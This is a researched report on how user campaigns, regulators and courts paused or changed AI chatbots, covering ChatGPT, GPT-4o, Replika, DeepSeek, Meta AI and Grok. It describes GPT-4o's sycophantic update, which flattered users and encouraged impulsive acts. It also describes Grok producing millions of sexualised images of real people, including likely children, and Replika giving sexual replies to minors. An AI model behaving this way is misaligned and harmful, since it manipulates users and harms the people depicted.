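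The new clauses came two days after uninstalls jumped, which suggests the campaign had an effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wrote that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday", according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. But Altman was answering several groups at once. The Decoder reported that employees had publicly questioned the deal and users had cancelled, and that Altman first wrote the message announcing the clauses for OpenAI's staff. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that doubts about civil liberties had led Altman to try to answer thousands of questions on X.

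The content of the change is a better guide to its cause than the timing. OpenAI closed a gap that critics of the contract had identified. It kept the deal, and the new clauses did not address the campaign's original grievance, Brockman's donations. This suggests that the detailed criticism shaped the change, while the cancellations may have affected how quickly OpenAI acted. The official explanations are less helpful. OpenAI said it wanted to make its principles clear, and a Pentagon official told Axios that the additions proved the dispute was never about mass surveillance.

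Despite the new terms, QuitGPT was still urging people to delete ChatGPT in June 2026, while OpenAI was considering a stock market listing (Caswell, 2026, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*).

### GPT-4o: complaints in both directions

ChatGPT's users had already changed OpenAI's decisions without a boycott. In 2025, their complaints led OpenAI to remove one version of the model GPT-4o and, a few months later, to bring back the whole model.

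#### The flattering update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the model agreed with and flattered them too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI announced no plan to bring the update back, so this was a withdrawal, but only of the update, and users kept the earlier version of GPT-4o.

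User feedback had helped cause the fault. OpenAI trains its models by rating their answers and making highly rated kinds of answer more likely. For this update it had added a rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. In a trial before launch, a small group of users had liked the new version. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the trial results and released the update.

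So the same public responded in opposite ways within days, depending on how OpenAI asked. A click on a single answer records whether it pleased someone at that moment, while the complaints came from people who had seen the behaviour repeatedly, or seen other people's examples, and could recognise a pattern. OpenAI later committed to testing for sycophancy before launch and to letting such problems block a release. It listed user feedback as one of several signals it had watched over the weekend, and did not attribute the rollback to complaints alone.

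#### Removal and return in August 2025

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Old conversations switched to the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had allowed no transition period, and found that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint in a public question-and-answer session with the company's staff.

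*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human (2026)*, a study of the backlash, shows why a newer model did not satisfy these users. Some had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around its answers, and felt its sudden removal had wiped out that effort. Others found GPT-5 less creative, or missed what they had experienced as a collaborator. Much of the anger was about control, because people whose livelihoods depended on the model had no say in when it disappeared.

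OpenAI relented almost at once. On 8 August Altman promised that subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o. It reappeared for them that weekend, behind a setting for older models, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. Plus users had therefore been without it for two or three days. Days later OpenAI put it back in the main menu for everyone on a paid plan. OpenAI did not restore it for people on the free plan, for whom it had been the default.

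The evidence that complaints caused the reversal is stronger here than for any of the boycotts, because OpenAI (2026) later wrote that it had restored GPT-4o after "clear feedback" from some paying users, who wanted more time to adapt and preferred the model's warmth. There is much weaker evidence that people left, and the reversal may have come too soon for many to have cancelled. It was also easy to make, since OpenAI still had the model and could offer it alongside GPT-5. GPT-5's launch was going badly at the time. Altman admitted that the part of the system that chose between versions had broken for much of a day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

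#### Retirement in February 2026

When Altman promised to return GPT-4o to Plus users, he wrote that OpenAI would watch usage while deciding how long to offer older models (Willison, 2025). He later pledged "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, about six months after restoring it.

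OpenAI's main evidence was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not explain whether that total included people on the free plan, who could not choose the model; if it did, the share among those who could was higher. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could be several hundred thousand people. OpenAI also argued that its newer models now offered what the complainers had asked for, including settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Users' objections had swayed the company in August, when they lost a model overnight to a faulty replacement, but did not in February, when the users affected were a small group with notice and an alternative.

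Businesses and schools could use GPT-4o a little longer, until 3 April, in their custom versions of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API, which lets other software connect to it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles (2026)* analysed online discussions and found that some former ChatGPT users also considered using the API or looked for another company's model.

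Access through the API is also ending. OpenAI scheduled the oldest version for removal on 23 October 2026, and GPT-4o is due to leave the API on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). Some supporters have responded with requests other than a return to ChatGPT. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reported that on 7 October 2026 one of them proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others could run it without OpenAI's help.

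## Data protection orders: ChatGPT, Replika, DeepSeek and Meta AI

Data protection authorities can forbid a company to process users' data, a stronger measure than the pressure users put on a company to change GPT-4o. Italy's authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, issued such orders against Replika and ChatGPT in 2023 and against DeepSeek in 2025. Companies paused at the request of regulators in South Korea and Ireland, while Brazil's regulator issued a binding order against Meta.

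### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug could also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of ChatGPT Plus subscribers. It fixed the bug the same day and emailed everyone whose data might have leaked, including 440 people in Italy. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of the leak from the press and opened an inquiry on its own initiative, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which it later fined OpenAI.

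OpenAI had reported the leak to Ireland's Data Protection Commission on 23 March, the day before it set up an Irish subsidiary. It later said it had expected the Irish regulator to tell the others. The Garante replied that OpenAI had no base in the EU at the time and should have notified Italy directly. The question of which country's regulator was in charge came up again three years later and decided the case.

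The inquiry soon moved beyond the leak to how OpenAI had built ChatGPT. On 30 March the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, used an emergency procedure to limit OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy, and the authority's board ratified the order on 8 April. The press release, reproduced in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, gave four grounds:

- OpenAI did not inform the people whose data it collected.
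- It appeared to have no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, which counts as inaccurate personal data.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, so children could receive unsuitable answers.

OpenAI could not run ChatGPT without processing users' data, so it blocked access from Italy and told the authority it was willing to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The block began on 31 March and counts as a compelled withdrawal, in the form of a suspension.

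OpenAI offered a meeting on 3 April, and its managers spoke to the Garante's board by video two days later. In letters of 6 and 7 April, the company asked the authority to revoke the order. The board instead offered to suspend it if OpenAI met nine conditions, listed in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

| Condition | Deadline (2023) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Explain publicly how it uses personal data for training, including data about non-users | 30 April | Published a new privacy policy and help page |
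| Let people in Italy object to this use, whether or not they have an account | 30 April | Added a form for people in Europe |
| Correct false personal data on request, or delete it if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Accepted requests by form or email, and kept researching correction |
| Show the privacy notice before registration and at a user's first return | 30 April | Added links to the home, login and registration pages, and a pop-up for existing users |
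| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April | Cited its "legitimate interest" instead |
| Let users opt out of training on their conversations | 30 April | Added an opt-out form |
| Ask everyone connecting from Italy for their age | 30 April | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users to confirm their age |
| Submit a plan for verifying ages, and start applying it by 30 September | 31 May | Proposed several methods, then hired the company Yoti |
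| Run a public information campaign, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran newspaper notices and an interview without prior agreement |

OpenAI had to meet only the first seven conditions before ChatGPT could return. The authority would suspend its order as soon as OpenAI did so, but reserved the right to step in again if the measures proved inadequate. OpenAI reported compliance on 28 April, and ChatGPT reopened in Italy that day after being closed for 28 days.

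OpenAI did not have to retrain its models or delete the data it had already used. The first seven conditions required it to give people information, provide forms and ask users their age. These measures only partly resolved two of the original objections, because OpenAI still could not reliably correct false statements about people, and children could lie about their age.

The two later conditions caused more trouble, perhaps because ChatGPT was already back. On 15 May OpenAI presented its campaign as complete, consisting mainly of an interview with its technology chief, Mira Murati, notices in the print editions of *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, and a web page. The Garante objected that OpenAI had agreed none of this with it and, by its own later account, dismissed the plans for newspapers and television in June as below expectations. OpenAI met the September deadline for age checks by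 contracting Yoti, which could estimate a user's age from a selfie or read it from an identity document. The Garante pursued its complaint about the campaign through a fine and never reimposed the block over it.

### The fine and the Rome court

The Garante brought formal charges in January 2024. On 2 November it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. The Garante found that OpenAI had not reported the leak to the regulator, had trained ChatGPT's models without first identifying a legal basis, had informed people poorly, had not verified users' ages and had not run the campaign ordered in 2023.

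The main dispute was about timing. OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview, without expecting it to become a major consumer service, and that the GDPR began to apply only once people in the EU were using it. OpenAI completed a first draft of its legal assessment on 24 February 2023. The authority considered this too late, because a company must identify its legal basis before it starts processing data, and OpenAI had trained the models well before the launch.

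SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI also objected to the size of the fine, saying it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period. That implies Italian revenue of a little over €750,000, so OpenAI probably lost very little in sales by closing the Italian service for a month.

In March 2025 a court in Rome suspended the fine while it heard OpenAI's challenge, on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. The court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. It based its judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), on the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule, under which a company whose data processing affects several EU countries answers mainly to the authority in the country where it has its main EU base. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act on its own territory. But on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the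 Garante brought its charges, Ireland's regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment.

The Garante had sent Ireland its files on continuing breaches and kept those on breaches that had ended before that date. Judge Damiana Colla rejected this division. Under a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, a case moves to the new lead authority if no final decision has been made. Colla also objected that the Garante's approach would require a court to examine the breaches in detail before it could tell which authority had the power to examine them. Other national authorities had already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

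The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stressed that the court therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). The court also did not rule on the emergency order of March 2023, which OpenAI had not challenged in this case. That order lasted four weeks and changed how ChatGPT treated people's data. The proceedings ended after three years with no fine. By then the decision imposing the fine had disappeared from the authority's website, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

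The ruling makes a repeat of the 2023 order harder. OpenAI now has a lead authority in Ireland, so another country's regulator would have to use the GDPR's urgency procedure (Article 66) to act against it alone, and such a measure can last no more than three months. A company without an EU base does not have this protection.

### What the ban did to people's work

Italy's ban gave economists an unusual chance to study the loss of a chatbot, because everyone in Italy lost access at once while people in neighbouring countries kept it. The studies below use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in Italy with the change elsewhere over the same days. This removes the effect of anything that affects all the countries equally, such as a shared holiday.

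#### The 50% figure

The first result appeared within three weeks of the ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban.

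The figure covers only software releases, which are finished versions that other people can download, by users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. On an average day about 2.4% of these users published a release, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points, or half. Broader measures of the same users' activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for users who listed no organisation. The effect on releases had disappeared by the third business day.

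Kreitmeir and Raschky then replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covering more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared Monday to Thursday of the week before the ban with the same four days after it, stopping before Good Friday. Overall, they found no significant change in whether Italians produced any output on a given day. However, the daily chance that an Italian user closed an "issue", GitHub's name for a reported bug or task, fell by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4%, or by about a third.

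Less experienced users, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did slightly better without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing output on a given day rose by about two percentage points from 23%, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. The effect was largest two days after the ban and then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that beginners lose time to wrong answers they cannot recognise, but said ChatGPT might instead have been a distraction. The same comparison for the week before Easter 2022, when there was no ban, showed no similar pattern.

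#### A longer window

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after it. They matched Italians with foreign users who had similar profiles and earlier activity, and counted the projects, code changes and proposed changes each person made per week.

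On this measure, Italian productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban. It fell by about 15% among the newest quarter of users, who had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced programmers showed no significant drop, but those in the middle half took up 15% fewer new programming languages. After the ban, Italians reviewed and discussed other people's code 9.6% more than before it. Bonabi and colleagues attributed this to time that ChatGPT freed up, but ChatGPT had also been available before the ban, so its return alone does not explain the increase.

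Bonabi and colleagues suggested that the longer period explains the disagreement, but their own weekly figures weaken this explanation. They found that output was 7.9% lower in the first week of the ban, which is nearly the same week in which Kreitmeir and Raschky saw no overall change. Their estimates for the second and third weeks were close to zero, and a drop appeared again in the fourth. The teams' different comparison countries and definitions of inexperience may matter more. One study counted the newest half of users as inexperienced, and the other counted the newest quarter. Until someone reruns both analyses with the same definitions, the ban does not settle whether ChatGPT helped or hindered beginners in 2023.

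#### Analysts and share prices

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, compared financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts covering the same companies. During the ban, the Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts and appeared to use AI less, based on software that detects AI-written text. The drop was larger among analysts whose earlier reports had looked more AI-assisted, which makes it more likely that the ban was the cause. Forecasts also became less accurate, and the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened.

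In an earlier working paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, the same team (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) estimated that shares in Italian companies with greater exposure to generative AI underperformed those of less exposed ones by about 9% during the ban. This reflects what investors expected, not work that the companies lost. It seems too large for the loss of a chatbot for one month, four months after its release, unless investors feared a much longer ban or wider limits on AI.

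#### Getting round the block

Google searches about VPNs, which can be used to get around the block, rose in Italy during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted mix of other EU countries chosen to match its earlier behaviour. On 3 April, the first working day of the ban, searches were 52 percentage points higher in Italy than in this comparison group, on Google's scale of relative interest. Over the working week, they were 21 points higher on average. The scale does not show how many people searched or how many then used a VPN.

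Data on Tor, a network that hides users' locations, are a closer measure of actual use. The number of Italians connecting through ordinary Tor entry points hardly changed, but connections through "bridges", unlisted entry points that websites and firewalls find harder to recognise, rose by about 9% over the week. The rise is consistent with people trying to reach a site that blocked Italian addresses, although the data do not record which sites they visited.

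The productivity studies probably understate the effect of losing access to ChatGPT, because they count Italians who kept using it through a VPN as having no access. But some of the disruption in the first days may have come from the search for a workaround. Kreitmeir and Raschky favoured that explanation for the fall in releases in the first version of their paper.

The ban also left GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, available in Italy. Bonabi and colleagues checked whether programmers had switched to it by comparing programming languages that Copilot fully supported with those it did not. Productivity fell similarly in both groups, so switching was probably limited.

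A four-week ban can show how people cope with a sudden interruption, but not what would happen if a country did without chatbots for years, because companies would then buy other tools, retrain staff or move work abroad. Most Italian users also learned on day 12 that ChatGPT was likely to return by the end of the month, so they had little reason to make lasting changes. None of the GitHub researchers knew which programmers had used ChatGPT, so their estimates are averages over users and non-users. The tool was also much weaker than those of 2026.

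### Replika

Replika, made by the US company Luka, is a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner. The Garante used the same emergency power against it on 2 February 2023, eight weeks before the ChatGPT order. The Garante was concerned that Replika processed data unlawfully and failed to protect minors, according to The Verge's *Italian regulators order ChatGPT ban over alleged violation of data privacy laws*. Replika asked for little more than a name, an email address and a gender at registration, and in the Garante's tests it gave sexual replies even when the user had indicated that they were a child.

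On 22 June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the order if Luka improved its privacy notice and put effective age barriers in place. By then the restriction had lasted 140 days, five times as long as ChatGPT's. The outage lasted at least that long, since Luka still had to meet the conditions, but it is uncertain when Italians regained normal access.

In 2025 the authority also fined Luka €5 million because, when the order was issued, it had no valid legal basis, a poor privacy notice and no working age check. The authority found that Replika's newer age checks were still deficient. The 2023 conditions were therefore enough to end the emergency order but did not fix the problem that had most worried the regulator.

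### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that people downloaded millions of times within days. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the company which personal data it collected, where it stored the data and whether it used the data for training. The app disappeared from Italian app stores the next day, before the Garante had issued any order. DeepSeek then replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered the two Chinese companies behind the service to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

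South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission also began by questioning DeepSeek, but the company responded differently. It appointed a local representative and conceded that it had not paid enough attention to Korean privacy law. At the commission's recommendation, it paused new downloads of its app in South Korea on the evening of 15 February. People who already had the app could still use it, and the website stayed open.

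The commission reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent, and had passed the text of users' prompts to a cloud company linked to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek had stopped sending the prompts earlier that month. The commission told it to delete the prompts already sent and to establish a legal basis for its transfers abroad. Downloads resumed on 28 April, 72 days after they had stopped, with a revised privacy policy.

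The Korean restriction ended because DeepSeek accepted that the regulator had authority over it and changed the practices at issue. In Italy, talks broke down over whether the regulator had that authority. The Garante used the same legal power against OpenAI, which wrote to the authority within four days of the order and was back in four weeks. DeepSeek may have judged the Italian market too small to justify accepting European law, though it has not explained its choice.

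It is unclear whether Italy's order is still in force. The Garante (2026) began its review of 2025 with the decision to limit the two companies' data processing, which confirms that the order was made but not that it still applies. If the authority has never lifted it, the order had been in force for 674 days by 5 December 2026. That figure would be a better measure of the legal restriction than of Italians' actual access, because the authority could get DeepSeek removed from the app stores but has much less power over a website run from China by a company that rejects its jurisdiction.

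### Meta AI in the EU and Brazil

Meta's dispute with European regulators was about AI training. In spring 2024 the company told European users that from 26 June it would train its models on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. People could object by filling in a form. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, arguing that Meta needed users' consent first.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead authority for Meta, asked the company to wait. Meta said it was disappointed but agreed on 14 June, so no regulator had to issue an order. It also held back its assistant, Meta AI, from the EU, arguing that a model without local data would give Europeans a second-rate product. The regulator had not asked for this, and Meta may have done it partly to apply pressure by letting users see the effects of the delay.

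Meta launched Meta AI in EU countries in March 2025 as a text-only assistant and stressed that it had not trained the underlying model on EU users' data. It began training on public posts on 27 May 2025, 11 months later than planned. Before that, the European Data Protection Board had published an opinion that a company's legitimate interest can justify training under certain conditions. Meta had also made its objection form easier to use and given people more notice, but it still did not ask for consent, which was noyb's main demand. A German consumer group sought an injunction against the training shortly before it began, but a court in Cologne refused.

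These 11 months are the length of a delay, unlike the duration given for ChatGPT. Meta had not yet started the training or launched the assistant in the EU, so nobody lost a tool they were already using.

On 2 July 2024, after Meta's new privacy policy had taken effect in Brazil, the national data protection authority, ANPD, issued an interim order requiring Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI. The order set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day of non-compliance. ANPD objected that the opt-out was hard to find and use, and that the training could include children's data.

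In mid-July Meta again withdrew more than the regulator had demanded, switching off generative AI features it already offered in Brazil, although the order covered only training. ANPD lifted the ban on 30 August, after 59 days, once Meta had presented a plan to notify users, simplify the opt-out and exclude data from people under 18. Meta had to notify users before it could resume training, so the interruption lasted somewhat longer than the order.

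Brazil's order ended much sooner than the delay Meta had voluntarily accepted in Europe, though both led to clearer notice and an easier way to object. ANPD had to assess only one company's plan, while the Irish regulator first sought a common position among the EU's national authorities on whether such training was lawful at all. The opinion that set out this position did not come until December 2024.

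## Grok's undressing images: company limits, national blocks and a court injunction

The data protection authorities mostly objected to how companies collected and used personal information, but the objection to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was to the pictures it produced. From late December 2025, users of the social network X used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images. Within three months, xAI had limited the feature, three governments had temporarily blocked the chatbot, and a Dutch court had forbidden it to undress people in images without their consent. British and EU regulators opened investigations in the same weeks, and both were still running in the autumn.

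### How many images

People can use Grok through its app, on grok.com or on X, where they write to its account and it replies publicly. Around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit pictures posted on the platform, according to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026). Many complaints began to arrive after an "edit image" button appeared, DW reported. The button worked on any picture a user came across, including other people's.

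Requests surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, 14 times as many as in the previous nine. These totals, reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), come from a company that collects posts on X, so they are close to a direct count. There are only estimates of how many of the images were sexualised.

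Three groups made such estimates from samples. The research group AI Forensics published the first in *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). Conger and colleagues made another for The New York Times, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which studies online hate and disinformation, made the third.

| | Bouchaud | Conger and colleagues | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000, drawn at random |
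| Period | 25 December to 1 January | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Method | Google's Gemini model, with 100 images checked by hand | Two AI models, with a selection checked by hand | AI-assisted analysis |
| What it looked for | People in minimal clothing | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men or children |
| Share found | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total on X | None given | 1.8 million | 3 million |

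The shares differ partly because the groups used different criteria. CCDH included anyone in underwear or swimwear, while Conger and colleagues counted only women and called their figure conservative. CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests and did not try to establish consent, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Its three million images may therefore include some that the people shown wanted.

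CCDH found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample and scaled this up to an estimated 23,338 across X, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Each image in the sample represents about 231 on the platform. Sampling error alone could put the true total anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and misjudged ages could move it further. Some later accounts omit this uncertainty. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, wrote of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats the estimate as a minimum and assumes that every image CCDH classed as sexualised would meet the legal definition of abuse material.

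Bouchaud found a smaller share of such images. About 2% of the AI Forensics sample showed someone who looked 18 or younger. A manual check found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the sample, compared with CCDH's 0.5%. The AI Forensics sample began four days before the editing feature was announced and ended just as requests took off, which may explain much of the difference.

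### xAI's own limits

xAI changed Grok in several steps during January. Its lawyers later told the Amsterdam court that on about 4 January it had strengthened the filters against sexualised images of children. On 8 January, or 9 January by some accounts, X restricted Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. The number of images fell sharply, but the measure limited who could make them without limiting what they could make. Politicians and victims called it "insulting" and "not effective", as Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reported.

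On 14 January, X announced two limits. It stopped everyone, including subscribers, from using Grok's account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. It also blocked users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear wherever such images are illegal, according to DW. The second limit depended on the user's location, even if the person pictured lived elsewhere.

Both limits applied only to Grok on X. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's app and website still let people generate sexual content in private. xAI's lawyers said that by 20 January the company had extended its safeguards for pictures of real people to grok.com and applied them worldwide, but they did not mention the app.

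No authority had ordered these changes, but the company made them under official pressure. Malaysia's communications regulator had demanded preventive action on 3 January, before the first change. By 14 January, two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened its investigation. The limits are therefore best classed with requested pauses rather than as voluntary changes, although no regulator is known to have asked for a paywall.

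Outside tests in January found that the changes had partly worked. The share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Most of the drop came before X announced the limits on content. A paywall reduces the number of images but doesn't necessarily change what they show, so xAI had probably tightened its filters before announcing it, unless subscribers asked for different pictures.

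AI Forensics also found that Grok's website and app could still produce full nudity and sexual acts, far more explicit than anything on X. On 19 January it was still finding images of people it suspected were minors, which it passed to French regulators. On 16 January The Guardian reported that it had used Grok to turn photographs of clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis, and had posted the results on X with no sign of moderation. The Amsterdam court later quoted this article. Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still dress women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

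New filters also did not remove images already online. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible on X, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

### Blocks in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

On 10 January 2026, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. The communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said the block would protect women, children and the wider community from fake pornography (Fortune, 2026). Malaysia followed the next day. The Lowy Institute's *What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance* reports that the Philippines announced a ban on 15 January and treated Grok's undressing of people as a cybercrime. All three blocks were compelled suspensions that restricted access to the whole chatbot, including for people who used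 it for other purposes.

Malaysia gave the fullest explanation of why xAI's measures were insufficient. Its regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission, sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January and received replies on 7 and 9 January. According to The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026), the companies relied mainly on users to report harmful images and did not address risks in the tool's design. By the time someone reports an image, it is already public. The commission said Grok would stay blocked until xAI had effective safeguards, particularly for women and children.

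| Country | Block began | Access restored | Days | What the authority relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February | 22 | A written commitment from X |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | 12 | A meeting with the companies and confirmation of new safeguards |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | 5 | An assessment by several agencies and promises from xAI |

ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) is the source for the Philippine dates and puts the start of the block on the day after the announcement. It also says that all three countries had restored access by the weekend of 24–25 January. For the Philippines, the specific date of 21 January is more reliable, and for Indonesia the article is wrong. The Indonesian ministry announced its decision to restore access on 31 January and began the next day, according to the Indonesian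 National Police's *Ministry Normalizes Grok AI Access Following X Corp’s Compliance Commitment* (2026). Officials said the process was only beginning, so some Indonesians may have waited longer than 22 days.

The Lowy Institute said the three governments acted quickly partly because they had already blocked websites over pornography, gambling and illegal sales, and so had the legal powers and technical means. It argued that religious conservatism alone did not explain their response, because other conservative countries with similar problems had not acted as aggressively.

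#### The terms of return

Indonesia offers the clearest example of access being restored on conditions. X promised in writing to strengthen technical protections, restrict certain features, enforce its internal policies more strictly and activate incident-response procedures, according to Marketech APAC (2026). Alexander Sabar, the official who supervises digital services, called the commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process" in a statement reported in The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). The ministry could suspend Grok again if it found violations.

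Malaysia's regulator met representatives of the companies on 21 January and lifted its block two days later. It warned that it would deal firmly with any breach of Malaysian law. Philippine officials appeared the easiest to persuade. xAI promised to modify Grok for the local market and exclude pornographic content completely, according to AFP's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). Renato Paraiso, of the Philippine cybercrime agency, told reporters that officials had checked the safeguards and were satisfied.

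These terms were looser than the nine conditions, each with a deadline, that Italy had set for ChatGPT. X could do some work on each of the four steps it promised Indonesia without stopping the abuse. None of the three governments announced a standard, such as a maximum failure rate in testing, that would let outsiders judge whether X had kept its word.

### The Amsterdam injunction

The next order came from a lawsuit by Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online sexual abuse. Offlimits had received a surge of reports after the editing feature launched and concluded that regulators were too slow (Jahangir, 2026, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*). On 4 February it wrote to xAI and X demanding that they stop generating such images. When they did not answer, it applied for an urgent hearing on 19 February, with support from Fonds Slachtofferhulp,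 a victims' fund. The defendants were xAI and two X companies, the American one and the Irish one that runs X in Europe.

#### The test on 9 March

In a letter of 6 March, the companies' lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok still allowed non-consensual intimate images of real people or images of child sexual abuse. The two sides met on 9 March. Offlimits said its tests showed otherwise, and the lawyers asked for the prompts, accounts and dates so that xAI could investigate.

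Later that day Offlimits tested Grok again. It uploaded a photograph of a real man and asked for a video of him undressing. Grok produced one without checking whether he had agreed. On 11 March, the day before the hearing, Offlimits sent the companies examples and wrote that both free and paid accounts still allowed such images. The court's reasoning dates the companies' denial to the day of the test, but its account of the facts dates the letter three days earlier. The discrepancy makes little difference to xAI's case, because its lawyers maintained the denial at the hearing.

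This test is also the best evidence on whether abuse remained possible after the national blocks ended. It took place five weeks after Indonesia began restoring access, and xAI had described its January safeguards as worldwide. So users in Southeast Asia could probably have done the same, unless xAI had given those countries stricter filters, as it promised the Philippines. One successful attempt cannot show how often Grok failed or how many people still used it this way.

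#### The defence and the ruling

xAI defended itself on several grounds. It pointed to its new safeguards and reported that when it repeated the prompts Offlimits had used, Grok on X refused them. It argued that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. It also said that nobody could technically guarantee complete compliance.

The judge found that the last argument contradicted xAI's claim that such images were now impossible. The safeguards xAI described also seemed not to cover the app. xAI had not tested prompts that mentioned children's ages, because such prompts are prohibited, so it had little basis for certainty about them. On the role of users, the judge decided that xAI controlled what Grok could do and was the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it was also liable for them.

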